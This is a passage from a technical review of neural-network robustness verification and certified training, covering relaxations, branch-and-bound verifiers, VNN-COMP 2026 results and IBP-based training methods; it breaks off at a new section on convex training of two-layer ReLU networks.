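Two networks can compute the same function and have different relaxed bounds. Mao and colleagues prove that, for any network and any polyhedral set of inputs, an equivalent network exists on which the best layer-wise relaxation is exact. They add layers that clip the output to the interval between its true minimum and maximum. Clipping leaves the network's actual outputs unchanged but removes the impossible values that the relaxation had allowed.

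The construction is not a practical method, because it uses the very bounds that the verifier is trying to compute. It also does not need a multi-neuron relaxation. Let $v$ be the original output, with true minimum $p$ and maximum $q$. The added layers compute

$$v' = p + \mathrm{ReLU}(v - p), \qquad v'' = q - \mathrm{ReLU}(q - v').$$

Even interval arithmetic is then enough to show that $v' \ge p$ and that $v''$ lies between $p$ and $q$. Clipping works for both multi-neuron and single-neuron relaxations when the set of inputs is fixed in advance, although Mao and colleagues present their theorem as a separation between the two.

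The differences appear when one network must have exact bounds on every box of inputs. For example, the absolute value can be written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. On $[-1,1]$, interval arithmetic gives this network an upper bound of 2. The triangle relaxation bounds the two terms by the chords $\tfrac12(1+x)$ and $\tfrac12(1-x)$, which add up to the exact bound of 1. Its bounds for this network are also exact on every other interval.

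Baader and colleagues (2024) studied which functions have such a network under each relaxation. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, even the triangle, the tightest single-neuron relaxation, can be exact only for piecewise linear functions of one variable. For example, no ReLU network that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has exact triangle bounds. A single-neuron relaxation relates each neuron's output only to that neuron's total input. Relating the output to all the variables in the neuron's layer makes the relaxation exact for the two-neuron network above on every box, because the network's output is linear in $x_2$ and the ReLU. Nesting this network, as in $\max(\max(x_1,x_2),x_3)$, extends the result to the maximum of any number of inputs.

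Certified training has mostly used single-neuron relaxations. Mao and colleagues suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations might produce better networks, because these relaxations can bound more functions exactly. But even if a function can be represented by a network that they bound exactly, training might not find that network.

### Splitting the set of inputs

A verifier can also divide the inputs into pieces and take the worst bound over all the pieces. In the example with minimum 1, the inputs for which $u_1 = 0$ give the pairs on the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(0,2)$. This segment is convex, so the relaxation gives the exact minimum of 1. For the remaining inputs, the convex hull of the possible pairs is the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. It contains $(1, 0.5)$, so the bound is $0.5$. Splitting this piece again, according to whether the second neuron is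 on, gives another segment and the triangle $u_1 + u_2 \le 1$. Both are convex, and the bound on each is 1, so three pieces are enough to recover the exact minimum.

In general, the best layer-wise relaxation is exact on a piece if the piece is a convex polytope and every layer maps it to another convex polytope. This can happen while some neurons are still unstable, as with the second neuron in the first piece. A verifier based on triangles may have to keep splitting until every neuron in a piece is stable. Mao and colleagues prove that the multi-neuron relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron one in the worst case, if each verifier stops as soon as its own condition guarantees an exact bound. They also give a family of networks for which the multi-neuron relaxation needs exponentially fewer pieces than DeepPoly. The comparison assumes the verifier can compute the hull of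 a whole layer. For large layers, practical verifiers have to use weaker joint constraints, and the theorem does not give the number of pieces these would need.

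## How do verifiers turn dual bounds into exact answers?

A negative dual bound can mean that the network is vulnerable or that the relaxation is too loose. Verifiers that must give a definite answer use branch and bound. They choose an unstable neuron and split the inputs into two cases, one where the neuron is on and one where it is off. The neuron is linear within each case and needs no triangle relaxation, so the bound is at least as good as before. A case with a positive bound is finished, and the verifier splits the others again.

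In the running example, the margin is $m(x) = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, and the LP proves only $m \ge -0.5$. Let us split the first neuron. If it is off, only the other neuron lowers the margin, by at most 2, so $m \ge 0.5$. If it is on, its output is $x_1+x_2$ and the other neuron keeps its chord:

$$m \ge 2.5 - (x_1+x_2) - \big(1 + \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)\big) = 1.5 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2.$$

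This equals $-0.5$ at $(1,1)$, so the case is still unproven. Splitting the second neuron resolves it, because the margin is $2.5 - x_1 - x_2$ if that neuron is off and $2.5 - 2x_1$ if it is on, and both are at least $0.5$ on the square. Together, the three cases prove that the true minimum is $0.5$.

The search can also end with a counterexample. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) explain in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* that the margin at any input is an upper bound on the minimum. A verifier therefore tests inputs on the real network during the search, and stops when it finds a negative margin or has no open cases left. The search must end because, once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each case and an LP gives the exact minimum.

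With $n$ unstable neurons, there can be $2^n$ cases. Good bounds often let the verifier finish most of them early, but this fails for some networks. One example is a network made of $k$ copies of the running example, each with its own two inputs, whose margin is $2k + 0.5$ minus the sum of the outputs of all $2k$ neurons. The true minimum is still $0.5$. Every copy with an open gap lowers the bound by 1, so the verifier cannot finish a case until it has closed the gap in every copy. Closing the gap in one copy takes three cases, so closing it in all of them takes $3^k$. For 20 copies, which have 40 neurons, that is about 3.5 billion cases.

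The number of cases also depends on which neurons the verifier splits. De Palma and colleagues rank the neurons with a quick estimate and then compute dual bounds for the best few. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) look at the point where the relaxed network fails. Suppose neurons A and B have equal output weights, A's input ranges from $-2$ to 18, and B's ranges from $-4$ to 4. If the bound fails where A receives 8 and B receives 0, A's chord allows an output of 9 instead of 8, and B's chord allows 2 instead of 0. Splitting B removes the larger error, even though A has the wider range. Finding the point takes almost no extra work, because the dual bound is a linear function of the input and the signs of its coefficients determine the worst corner of the box.

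### One multiplier for each split

An LP solver can include a split constraint such as $x_1+x_2 \ge 0$ directly. Plain bound propagation uses the neuron's linear formula but ignores the constraint. For example, suppose the margin is $m(x) = 0.1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, which equals $0.1 + |x|$. If the neuron is on, the margin is $0.1 + x$. Bound propagation minimizes this over the whole interval and gets $-0.9$ at $x = -1$, where the neuron is off.

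Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, put the constraint back through the dual. When $x \ge 0$, the term $-\beta x$ is never positive for $\beta \ge 0$, so

$$m(x) \ge 0.1 + x - \beta x \ge 0.1 - |1-\beta|.$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the old bound, and setting $\beta = 1$ gives the exact minimum of $0.1$. Tuning the slope would also certify this tiny network without a split. In a case where a neuron with input $z$ is switched off, the added term is $+\beta z$.

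In a deep network, the backward pass carries one such term for each split neuron. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$, the result is

$$\max_{\beta\ge0}\; (a+P\beta)^\top x_0 + q^\top\beta + c - \varepsilon\|a+P\beta\|_1,$$

where the pass supplies $a$, $P$, $q$ and $c$. For each $\beta$, this is the worst-case margin of a linear classifier. Any $\beta \ge 0$ gives a valid bound, and with fixed slopes and pre-activation bounds the expression is concave in $\beta$. The best slopes and multipliers give exactly the optimum of the LP with split constraints. Tuning the pre-activation bounds too, as α-CROWN does, can improve on that LP.

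The multipliers also let the verifier discard impossible cases. Suppose two neurons have inputs $x$ and $x - 0.5$, and a case has the first off and the second on. No $x$ satisfies both $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 0.5$. Adding $\beta x$ and $\beta(0.5 - x)$ to the margin raises the bound by $0.5\beta$, so the bound grows without limit as $\beta$ increases, and the verifier can discard the case. Plain CROWN leaves out the split constraints, so its bound for an impossible case can stay negative even after every neuron has been split, and splitting with it is not exact. Wang and colleagues prove that splitting with β-CROWN is exact.

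All the cases go through the same matrix operations, so a graphics card can process them in large batches. The table gives averages for 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network, with a time limit of one hour per property.

| Verifier | Source of the bounds | Time | Cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | LP solver | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Fast and Complete | tuned slopes, no split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
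| BaDNB | Lagrangian decomposition | 309 s | 38,239 | 7% |
| β-CROWN | tuned slopes and split multipliers | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

β-CROWN examined about 200 times as many cases as the LP-based method in a twentieth of the time, though on different hardware.

Splitting the problem into many cases that are quick to bound can also certify more images than one tight relaxation. β-CROWN certified 699 of 1,000 images on the six-layer MNIST network, after a mixed-integer solver had tightened some of the hidden neurons' bounds. No relaxation in the previous section certified more than 441. On the large CIFAR-10 network where the first-order SDP method had certified 32.8% of the images, β-CROWN certified 46.5% of 200 images in about 32 seconds each, and 65% survived an attack.

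### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program describes the on and off cases with a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. For an unstable neuron with input $z$ between $\ell$ and $u$ and output $h$, the constraints are

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le ua, \qquad h \le z - \ell(1-a).$$

Setting $a = 0$ forces $h = 0$ and $z \le 0$, and setting $a = 1$ forces $h = z \ge 0$. If $a$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the largest $h$ lies on the chord, so the relaxation is exactly the triangle. In the running example, $z = 0$ and $a = \tfrac12$ allow an output of 1. A mixed-integer solver starts from the same LP and runs its own branch and bound on the variables $a$.

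On hard networks, more computing time helps either approach very little. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025), Liao, Genest and colleagues tested an MNIST network with only 500 ReLUs that was not trained for certification. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which builds on β-CROWN, certified 33% of the images in 10 seconds each and 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds, while attacks failed on 90%. A full mixed-integer program with a limit of 10,000 seconds also certified 40%. But for a network with 107,000 ReLUs whose training had made it easy to verify, two seconds per image were enough to settle every image.

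Liao and colleagues replace one large search with many small mixed-integer programs that bound the neurons layer by layer. Each program has 0-or-1 variables only for the few ReLUs that matter most. To choose these, they solve one LP and use its solution to estimate how much encoding each ReLU exactly would improve the bound. The estimate is never too low, so the method can safely ignore ReLUs with small estimates. For the same accuracy, it needs about a sixth as many 0-or-1 variables as an earlier selection rule. On the hard networks, α,β-CROWN left 20 to 58% of the images undecided after 2,000 seconds, while a short α,β-CROWN run combined with the small programs left 8 to 15%.

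In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) remove some of the variables without approximation. If a neuron in the last hidden layer has a positive output weight, minimizing the margin pushes its output $h$ down to the larger of 0 and $z$. The constraints $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$ are then enough, so only neurons with negative output weights need a variable. For an upper bound on the output, the signs are reversed, so computing both bounds takes half as many variables as usual. Xu and colleagues prove that the other layers allow no such saving unless P equals NP, but a verifier that bounds the network layer by layer can treat each layer in turn as the last. Their verifier does this, and its timeout rate was up to 40% lower than β-CROWN's.

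### Cutting planes and clipping

The verifier does not need to check the 3.5 billion cases in the example with 20 copies if it uses the fact that the two outputs in each copy add up to at most 2, which the joint-input relaxation proves. Adding this inequality to the dual for each copy, with a multiplier of 1, certifies the large network without a split. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane because it removes part of the relaxation but no point that the network can produce. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists two cutting-plane methods that α,β-CROWN uses. One of them, GCP-CROWN, adds general linear inequalities to the backward pass, each with its own multiplier.

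BICCOS derives new inequalities from finished cases. Suppose the verifier has certified the case in which neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. No counterexample can have that pattern, so the verifier may require

$$a_1 + a_2 + (1 - a_3) \le 2$$

in its search for one. This can tighten the bounds in other parts of the search, where the verifier has not yet split all three neurons.

Clip-and-Verify, a method from 2025, uses linear constraints to shrink the set of inputs. In the running example, the original dual bound is $m \ge 0.5 - x_1$, so a counterexample would need $x_1 \ge 0.5$. On that part of the square, both neurons have inputs between $-0.5$ and 2, and their chords become $0.8z + 0.4$. Therefore

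$$m \ge 2.5 - 1.6x_1 - 0.8 \ge 0.1,$$

and the network is certified without splitting a neuron. The verifier can also keep the constraint $x_1 \ge 0.5$ in the dual, with a multiplier like those for splits.

Clipping reduces the number of cases but adds work to each one. According to Wizwand's table of published results, *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, the most thorough version of clipping needed 5.3 million cases and 84 seconds on a set of control problems, compared with 142 million cases and 115 seconds for α,β-CROWN. On networks for databases and video streaming, Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP* shows that clipping halved the number of cases but increased the running time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. A version of clipping that does less computation took 1,166 seconds.

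### The 2026 competition

The annual VNN-COMP runs all verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 edition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, 24 of them in the main track. α,β-CROWN won in 2026, as it had every year from 2021 to 2024. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two people built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108, and PyRAT came third with 2,679. A deliberately simple entry that used α-CROWN without splitting found only 544 proofs, although it returned results on just 17 benchmarks.

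Six benchmarks account for 199 of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN did not solve. The table lists these six and the largest network in the competition.

| Networks | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, up to 76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks, up to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Fully connected image classifiers, up to 1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
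| TinyImageNet residual network, 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Convolutional networks trained for certification | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are not certified accuracies, because the organizers of several benchmarks removed the images that plain CROWN could certify, and the problems that use networks trained for certification include many on which α,β-CROWN had already run for a long time. Network size is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers are the smallest networks in the table, but they contain nonlinear functions such as softmax, which do not become linear after a finite number of splits. By contrast, four tools solved all 100 problems in a benchmark that encodes 3-SAT formulas in one hidden layer, the construction used to prove the NP-hardness result.

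### Rounding errors and proofs

The theorems behind these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ gives 0, while $(2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1$ gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore compute different margins, and a verifier's bounds also contain rounding errors.

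Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another returned an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 the input had to satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organizers computed the output with a fixed version of the same software. If that output met the conditions only within $10^{-4}$, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample did not count against tools that had claimed a proof.

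Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. Ladner and colleagues count one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, whose developer blames a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's error was on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. False proofs are harder to detect when nobody knows the right answer. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems and received full credit because no other tool found a counterexample. But ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the transformer benchmark's proposers warn that the benchmark may not expose false proofs, because they had removed most images with known adversarial examples.

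A separate program can check a proof if the verifier records its splits and the multipliers for each case. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole ball and recomputes every bound, including the pre-activation bounds, in exact arithmetic. The verifier can search in fast 32-bit arithmetic because weak duality gives a valid bound even when the multipliers are inaccurate. The running example has only three cases to check, but a β-CROWN search with 200,000 cases would produce a far larger proof. Ladner and colleagues list making proofs compulsory as a long-term goal for the competition.

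Even a checked proof of this kind applies to the network in exact arithmetic, not to the program that runs it. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) argue that safety-critical uses require a proof about the software itself, and they use verification tools that can reason about floating-point code.

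## Does training against a tighter bound produce a better certified network?

In the experiments in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021), training against the loosest bound usually produced the best network. The paper also states a theorem that a tighter bound does at least as well if training finds the best weights. Suppose that one method's bounds on the margins are at least as tight as another's for every network. For the weights with the highest certified accuracy under the looser method, the tighter method certifies the same images and perhaps more, so its best achievable certified accuracy is at least as high. The same reasoning holds in robust optimization, where a tighter safe approximation accepts more decisions, so a planner who can solve it never does worse by using it.

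### From the LP dual to intervals

Wong and Kolter's LP dual took too much computation for large networks, partly because it needs an $\ell_1$ norm $\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$ for every hidden neuron. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) estimates these norms instead. If the entries of a random vector $R$ follow the standard Cauchy distribution, the median of $|\hat\nu_1^\top R|$ equals $\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$. Passing a few such vectors through the dual network therefore gives an estimate, and the computation grows only linearly with the number of hidden neurons. The final certificate still needs the exact norm, because the estimate is not a guaranteed bound.

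On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 2/255$, certified error fell from 80% to 36.4%. The 36.4% is for a cascade of several networks, in which each image is classified by the first network that can certify its own prediction. It is not comparable with results for a single network, because a small perturbation can stop the first network from certifying, and a later network may then classify the image differently. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the best single network had a certified error of 78.22%.

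Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, reduced this to 67.96% with interval bound propagation (IBP), which trains on the bound from interval arithmetic. If a layer's inputs lie in a box with center $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs $Wz + b$ lie in a box with center $W\mu + b$ and half-widths $|W|r$. A ReLU is applied to both ends of each interval. Computing the bound takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so they could train larger networks and try many more settings. Training was unstable unless they raised $\varepsilon$ slowly from zero and gradually shifted weight from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss.

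IBP is very loose for most networks, but training can change the network until the bound is tight. The running example shows how. Replace its weights on $x_2$ by a number $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$m_t(x) = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + t x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - t x_2).$$

The true minimum on the square is $0.5$ for every $t$. The triangle LP gives $0.5 - t$ and IBP gives $0.5 - 2t$, so training on either bound lowers $t$. At $t = 0$ both bounds are exact, but the network no longer uses $x_2$. If $x_2$ helps classify unperturbed images, the network has lost accuracy without becoming more robust.

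CROWN-IBP, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses IBP for the hidden neurons' ranges and CROWN for the final bound, then moves gradually to pure IBP during training. According to the results collected in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$ was 33.38%, compared with 32.04% for Gowal and colleagues.

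### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured each relaxation's tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The hBox relaxation handles linear layers exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs.

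| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified, MNIST, 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP bound, without the move to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| LP dual with fixed slopes | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

IBP gave the best result in five of the six combinations of data set and network tested. The hBox row is the clearest evidence that the optimizer is the problem. hBox's bounds are provably tighter than IBP's for every network, so weights at least as good as IBP's must exist, but training did not find them.

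They trace the difficulty to how the bounds change as the weights change. Consider $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, where $w$ is a trainable weight. For $w$ between $-1$ and $1$, the true minimum is 1, and IBP finds it exactly. CROWN uses the lower line $z \ge 0$ when $w \le 0$ and the line $z \ge \hat z$ when $w > 0$. Its bound is therefore 1 up to $w = 0$ and equals $w$ after that, so it drops abruptly from 1 to nearly 0. The gradient is 0 before the jump and 1 after it, and neither value reflects the jump. In a large network, every unstable neuron can cause such jumps.

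The LP dual with fixed slopes is continuous. In this example it gives $(1 + w^2)/2$, which varies with $w$ even though the true minimum does not. The curvature comes from the chord's slope, $u/(u-\ell)$, which is a ratio of quantities that depend on the weights. In a deep network, each layer's ratios depend on those of the layers before it. To measure this complexity, Jovanović and colleagues move the first layer's weights a distance $\delta$ along the gradient and find the degree of the final bound as a ratio of polynomials in $\delta$. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the upper limit on the degree is 60,000 for CROWN and the LP dual. For IBP the degree is 1, so the bound is piecewise linear in $\delta$. High-degree functions like these can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

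The table cannot show that jumps cause the poor results, because the relaxations differ in several ways at once. In an experiment that better isolates the effect of jumps, Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening every neuron's interval, either by a constant amount or by an amount that jumps as the bounds change. The jumping versions are always tighter than the constant one. At one setting, the constant version certified 80.0% of MNIST images. A version with few jumps certified 81.8%, as expected from its tighter bounds, but one with a thousand times as many jumps certified 57.0%.

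They also tried to repair the relaxations, but none of the modified versions beat IBP. For example, always using $z \ge \hat z$ as CROWN's lower line removes the jump between the two lines but creates a new jump where a neuron switches off completely.

### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss is the problem, a better optimizer should make tight bounds useful again. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) average the loss over small random changes to the weights. This average is differentiable everywhere, even where the original loss jumps.

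The more faithful smoothing method draws 128 random changes to the weights at each step, evaluates the loss after adding and after subtracting each one, and moves the weights in the directions that lowered it. It needs no gradient of the bound. On a small CIFAR-10 network at $2/255$, ordinary training certified 37.7% of the images with IBP and 36.7% with CROWN. With smoothing, tighter bounds certified more images: 34.1% with IBP, 37.5% with CROWN-IBP and 39.0% with CROWN. Only the smoothed runs began from adversarially trained networks, so they can be compared fairly with each other but not with the ordinary runs.

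Smoothing did not help at $8/255$, where CROWN with smoothing certified 22.2% and ordinary IBP certified 25.7%. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large perturbations require the stronger regularization that loose bounds provide.

A less compute-intensive method averages the gradients at two randomly changed copies of the weights, which only doubles the computation. On a network with 1.25 million parameters at $2/255$, it reached 59.3% certified accuracy with CROWN bounds, compared with 56.4% for the best IBP-based method on the same network. CROWN still takes too much computation to train the 17-million-parameter network that researchers usually use to compare methods. IBP-based methods do better on that larger network than smoothed CROWN does on the smaller one.

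### Mixing an attack with a bound

Since 2020, the best results have come from training losses that are not upper bounds at all. An attack gives a lower bound $L_{\text{adv}}$ on the worst-case loss $L^*$, and IBP gives an upper bound $L_{\text{IBP}}$. MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains on a weighted average:

$$L_{\text{adv}} \le L^* \le L_{\text{IBP}}, \qquad L_{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

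The related method CC-IBP averages the margins instead of the losses. In the running example, the true minimum is $0.5$ and the IBP bound is $-1.5$. If the attack finds the worst input, CC-IBP with $\alpha = 0.01$ trains on a margin of $0.48$. This is almost equal to the true minimum, but the pressure to stop using $x_2$ is a hundred times weaker than with IBP alone. If the attack stalls where both neurons are off, the margin there is $2.5$, and the network trains on an average of $2.46$, far above the true minimum.

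*Certified Training* (Müller et al., 2022) introduced SABR, which applies IBP to a small box around the point the attack finds. Suppose the attack on the running example returns $(1,0)$ and the small box has a tenth of the original radius. SABR shifts the box's center to $(0.9, 0)$ to keep the box inside the original square. In this box, each neuron's input is at most $1.1$ and the margin is at least $0.3$. This bound is higher than the $-1.5$ that IBP gives on the full square, but it is guaranteed only for inputs in the small box.

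*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* calls such methods unsound, but the term applies only to the training loss. After training, a verifier computes a new bound over the whole ball, and that bound is valid however the network was trained. Training only has to produce a network on which the verifier succeeds. The IBP term helps by keeping the relaxation from becoming too loose, and branch and bound closes much of the remaining gap. For one MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, bounds without splitting certified 51.35% of the images, and branch and bound raised this to 63.24%.

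The best $\alpha$ depends on the radius. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used $\alpha = 0.004$ for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ at $8/255$. At the larger radius, both the loss and the results are much closer to those of plain IBP.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) built CTBench, a benchmark that trains the main methods with the same code and tunes each one systematically. Kaulen and colleagues then retuned the methods, with 300 training runs for each method on each data set. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. TinyImageNet has 200 classes. CC-Dist is De Palma's 2026 method. SortNet's architecture limits how fast the scores can change with the input, and the method does not use convex relaxations.

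| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, CTBench | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| IBP, retuned | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| SABR, retuned | 82.0 / 64.1 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 |
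| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

At the small radii, mixing an attack with IBP clearly beats IBP alone. At $8/255$, every IBP-based method certifies about 35%, only three points more than Gowal and colleagues did in 2018. SortNet certifies five points more than the best IBP-based method.

Kaulen and colleagues object to the usual practice of reporting one configuration per method. Each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a single pair of numbers may reflect the chosen trade-off as much as the quality of the method. They instead report each method's Pareto front, the set of configurations where neither accuracy can be improved without lowering the other. On these fronts, SABR tends to be better when clean accuracy matters most and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy does. Older methods also do better than their published results suggested. CROWN-IBP,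 for example, gained almost six points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$.

Researchers also commonly tune these methods on the test set, which is a more serious problem. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate validation images instead, every method did worse at $2/255$. The main results from Kaulen and colleagues and from De Palma also come from tuning on test images, so the figures in the table are probably somewhat too high. Differences of less than half a point are within the variation between training runs.

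### The price of a certificate

Adversarial training, which uses only the attack's loss, produces networks with much better clean accuracy but almost no certificates. De Palma compared these networks with CC-Dist networks of the same architecture. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks. The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images.

| Data set and $\varepsilon$ | Training | Clean | Survives AutoAttack | Certified |
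|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | adversarial | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% |

At $8/255$, certified training lowers clean accuracy by 23 points but accuracy under attack by fewer than five. The 0.0% results from the verifier's limit of ten minutes per image, not from proven vulnerability. The networks are also fairly small, and larger adversarially trained ones are considerably more accurate under attack.

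CC-Dist uses an adversarially trained network as a teacher. It adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss when the activations in the student's last hidden layer differ from the teacher's on the clean image. The penalty covers a range of student activations, obtained by mixing their values at the attacked input with their IBP bounds. On CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, adding the penalty raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, even though the verifier could certify almost none of the teacher's predictions. Teachers without adversarial training helped less, so the benefit seems to come from the robustness of the adversarially trained teacher's features.

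Certified training methods can also improve adversarial training. Networks trained on one-step attacks sometimes learn to resist only those attacks and fail against stronger ones. De Palma and colleagues found in *On Using Certified Training Towards Empirical Robustness* (2025) that a certified training method can prevent this failure and, in some settings, match training on multi-step attacks.

### Do norm balls describe real attacks?

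All these figures concern small changes to individual pixels. The certificate does not apply if an attacker rotates a photograph, changes the lighting or puts a sticker on a road sign, because these changes fall outside the ball. Guarantees in robust optimization also hold only inside the uncertainty set, but a planner can often estimate that set from measurement errors. An attacker has no reason to stay inside a set that a researcher chose for mathematical convenience.

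One reply is that duality does not depend on the norm ball. Wong and colleagues note that their method allows other input sets. Suppose an attacker can brighten or darken a whole image by up to $\rho$, but cannot change pixels separately. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the margin then falls by at most $\rho\,|\sum_i w_i|$ instead of $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. With the earlier weights $(3,-1)$ and $\rho=\varepsilon=0.4$, the largest drop is $0.8$ instead of $1.6$. Rotations are harder because they trace a curve through the space of images, and a convex relaxation has to enclose that curve in a larger set. For a sticker, it is hard to decide what the set should contain.

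Defenders of norm balls can also argue that any realistic set of harmless changes includes tiny changes to pixels, so a network that fails on the ball is not robust in any useful sense. On this argument, the certificate is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. De Palma accepts that high certified accuracy at one radius does not generally imply robustness to other perturbations, or to the same perturbations when the images come from a very different source.

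Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. They note that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" may create risks by raising users' expectations. A deployed system can certify a label that is wrong, and the certificate will not show whether an attacker changed the image by more than the certificate covers before the system received it.

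## Can the training of a two-layer ReLU network be written as a convex program?

Even without an adversary, the training problem is nonconvex in the weights, so gradient descent may not find the best ones. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, proved that a change of variables turns this problem into an equivalent convex one if the network has one hidden layer and is wide enough.

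Let the rows of $X$ be $n$ training inputs with $d$ entries each, and let $y$ list their labels. Neuron $j$ has hidden weights $u_j$ and output weight $a_j$. The training problem is

$$\min_{u_j,\,a_j}\; \tfrac12\Big\|\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Xu_j) - y\Big\|_2^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\|u_j\|_2^2 + a_j^2\big).$$

The vector $\mathrm{ReLU}(Xu_j)$ contains neuron $j$'s output on all $n$ inputs, and the second term is weight decay with strength $\beta > 0$. Appending a constant 1 to every input gives the neurons biases.

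### From weight decay to a robust constraint

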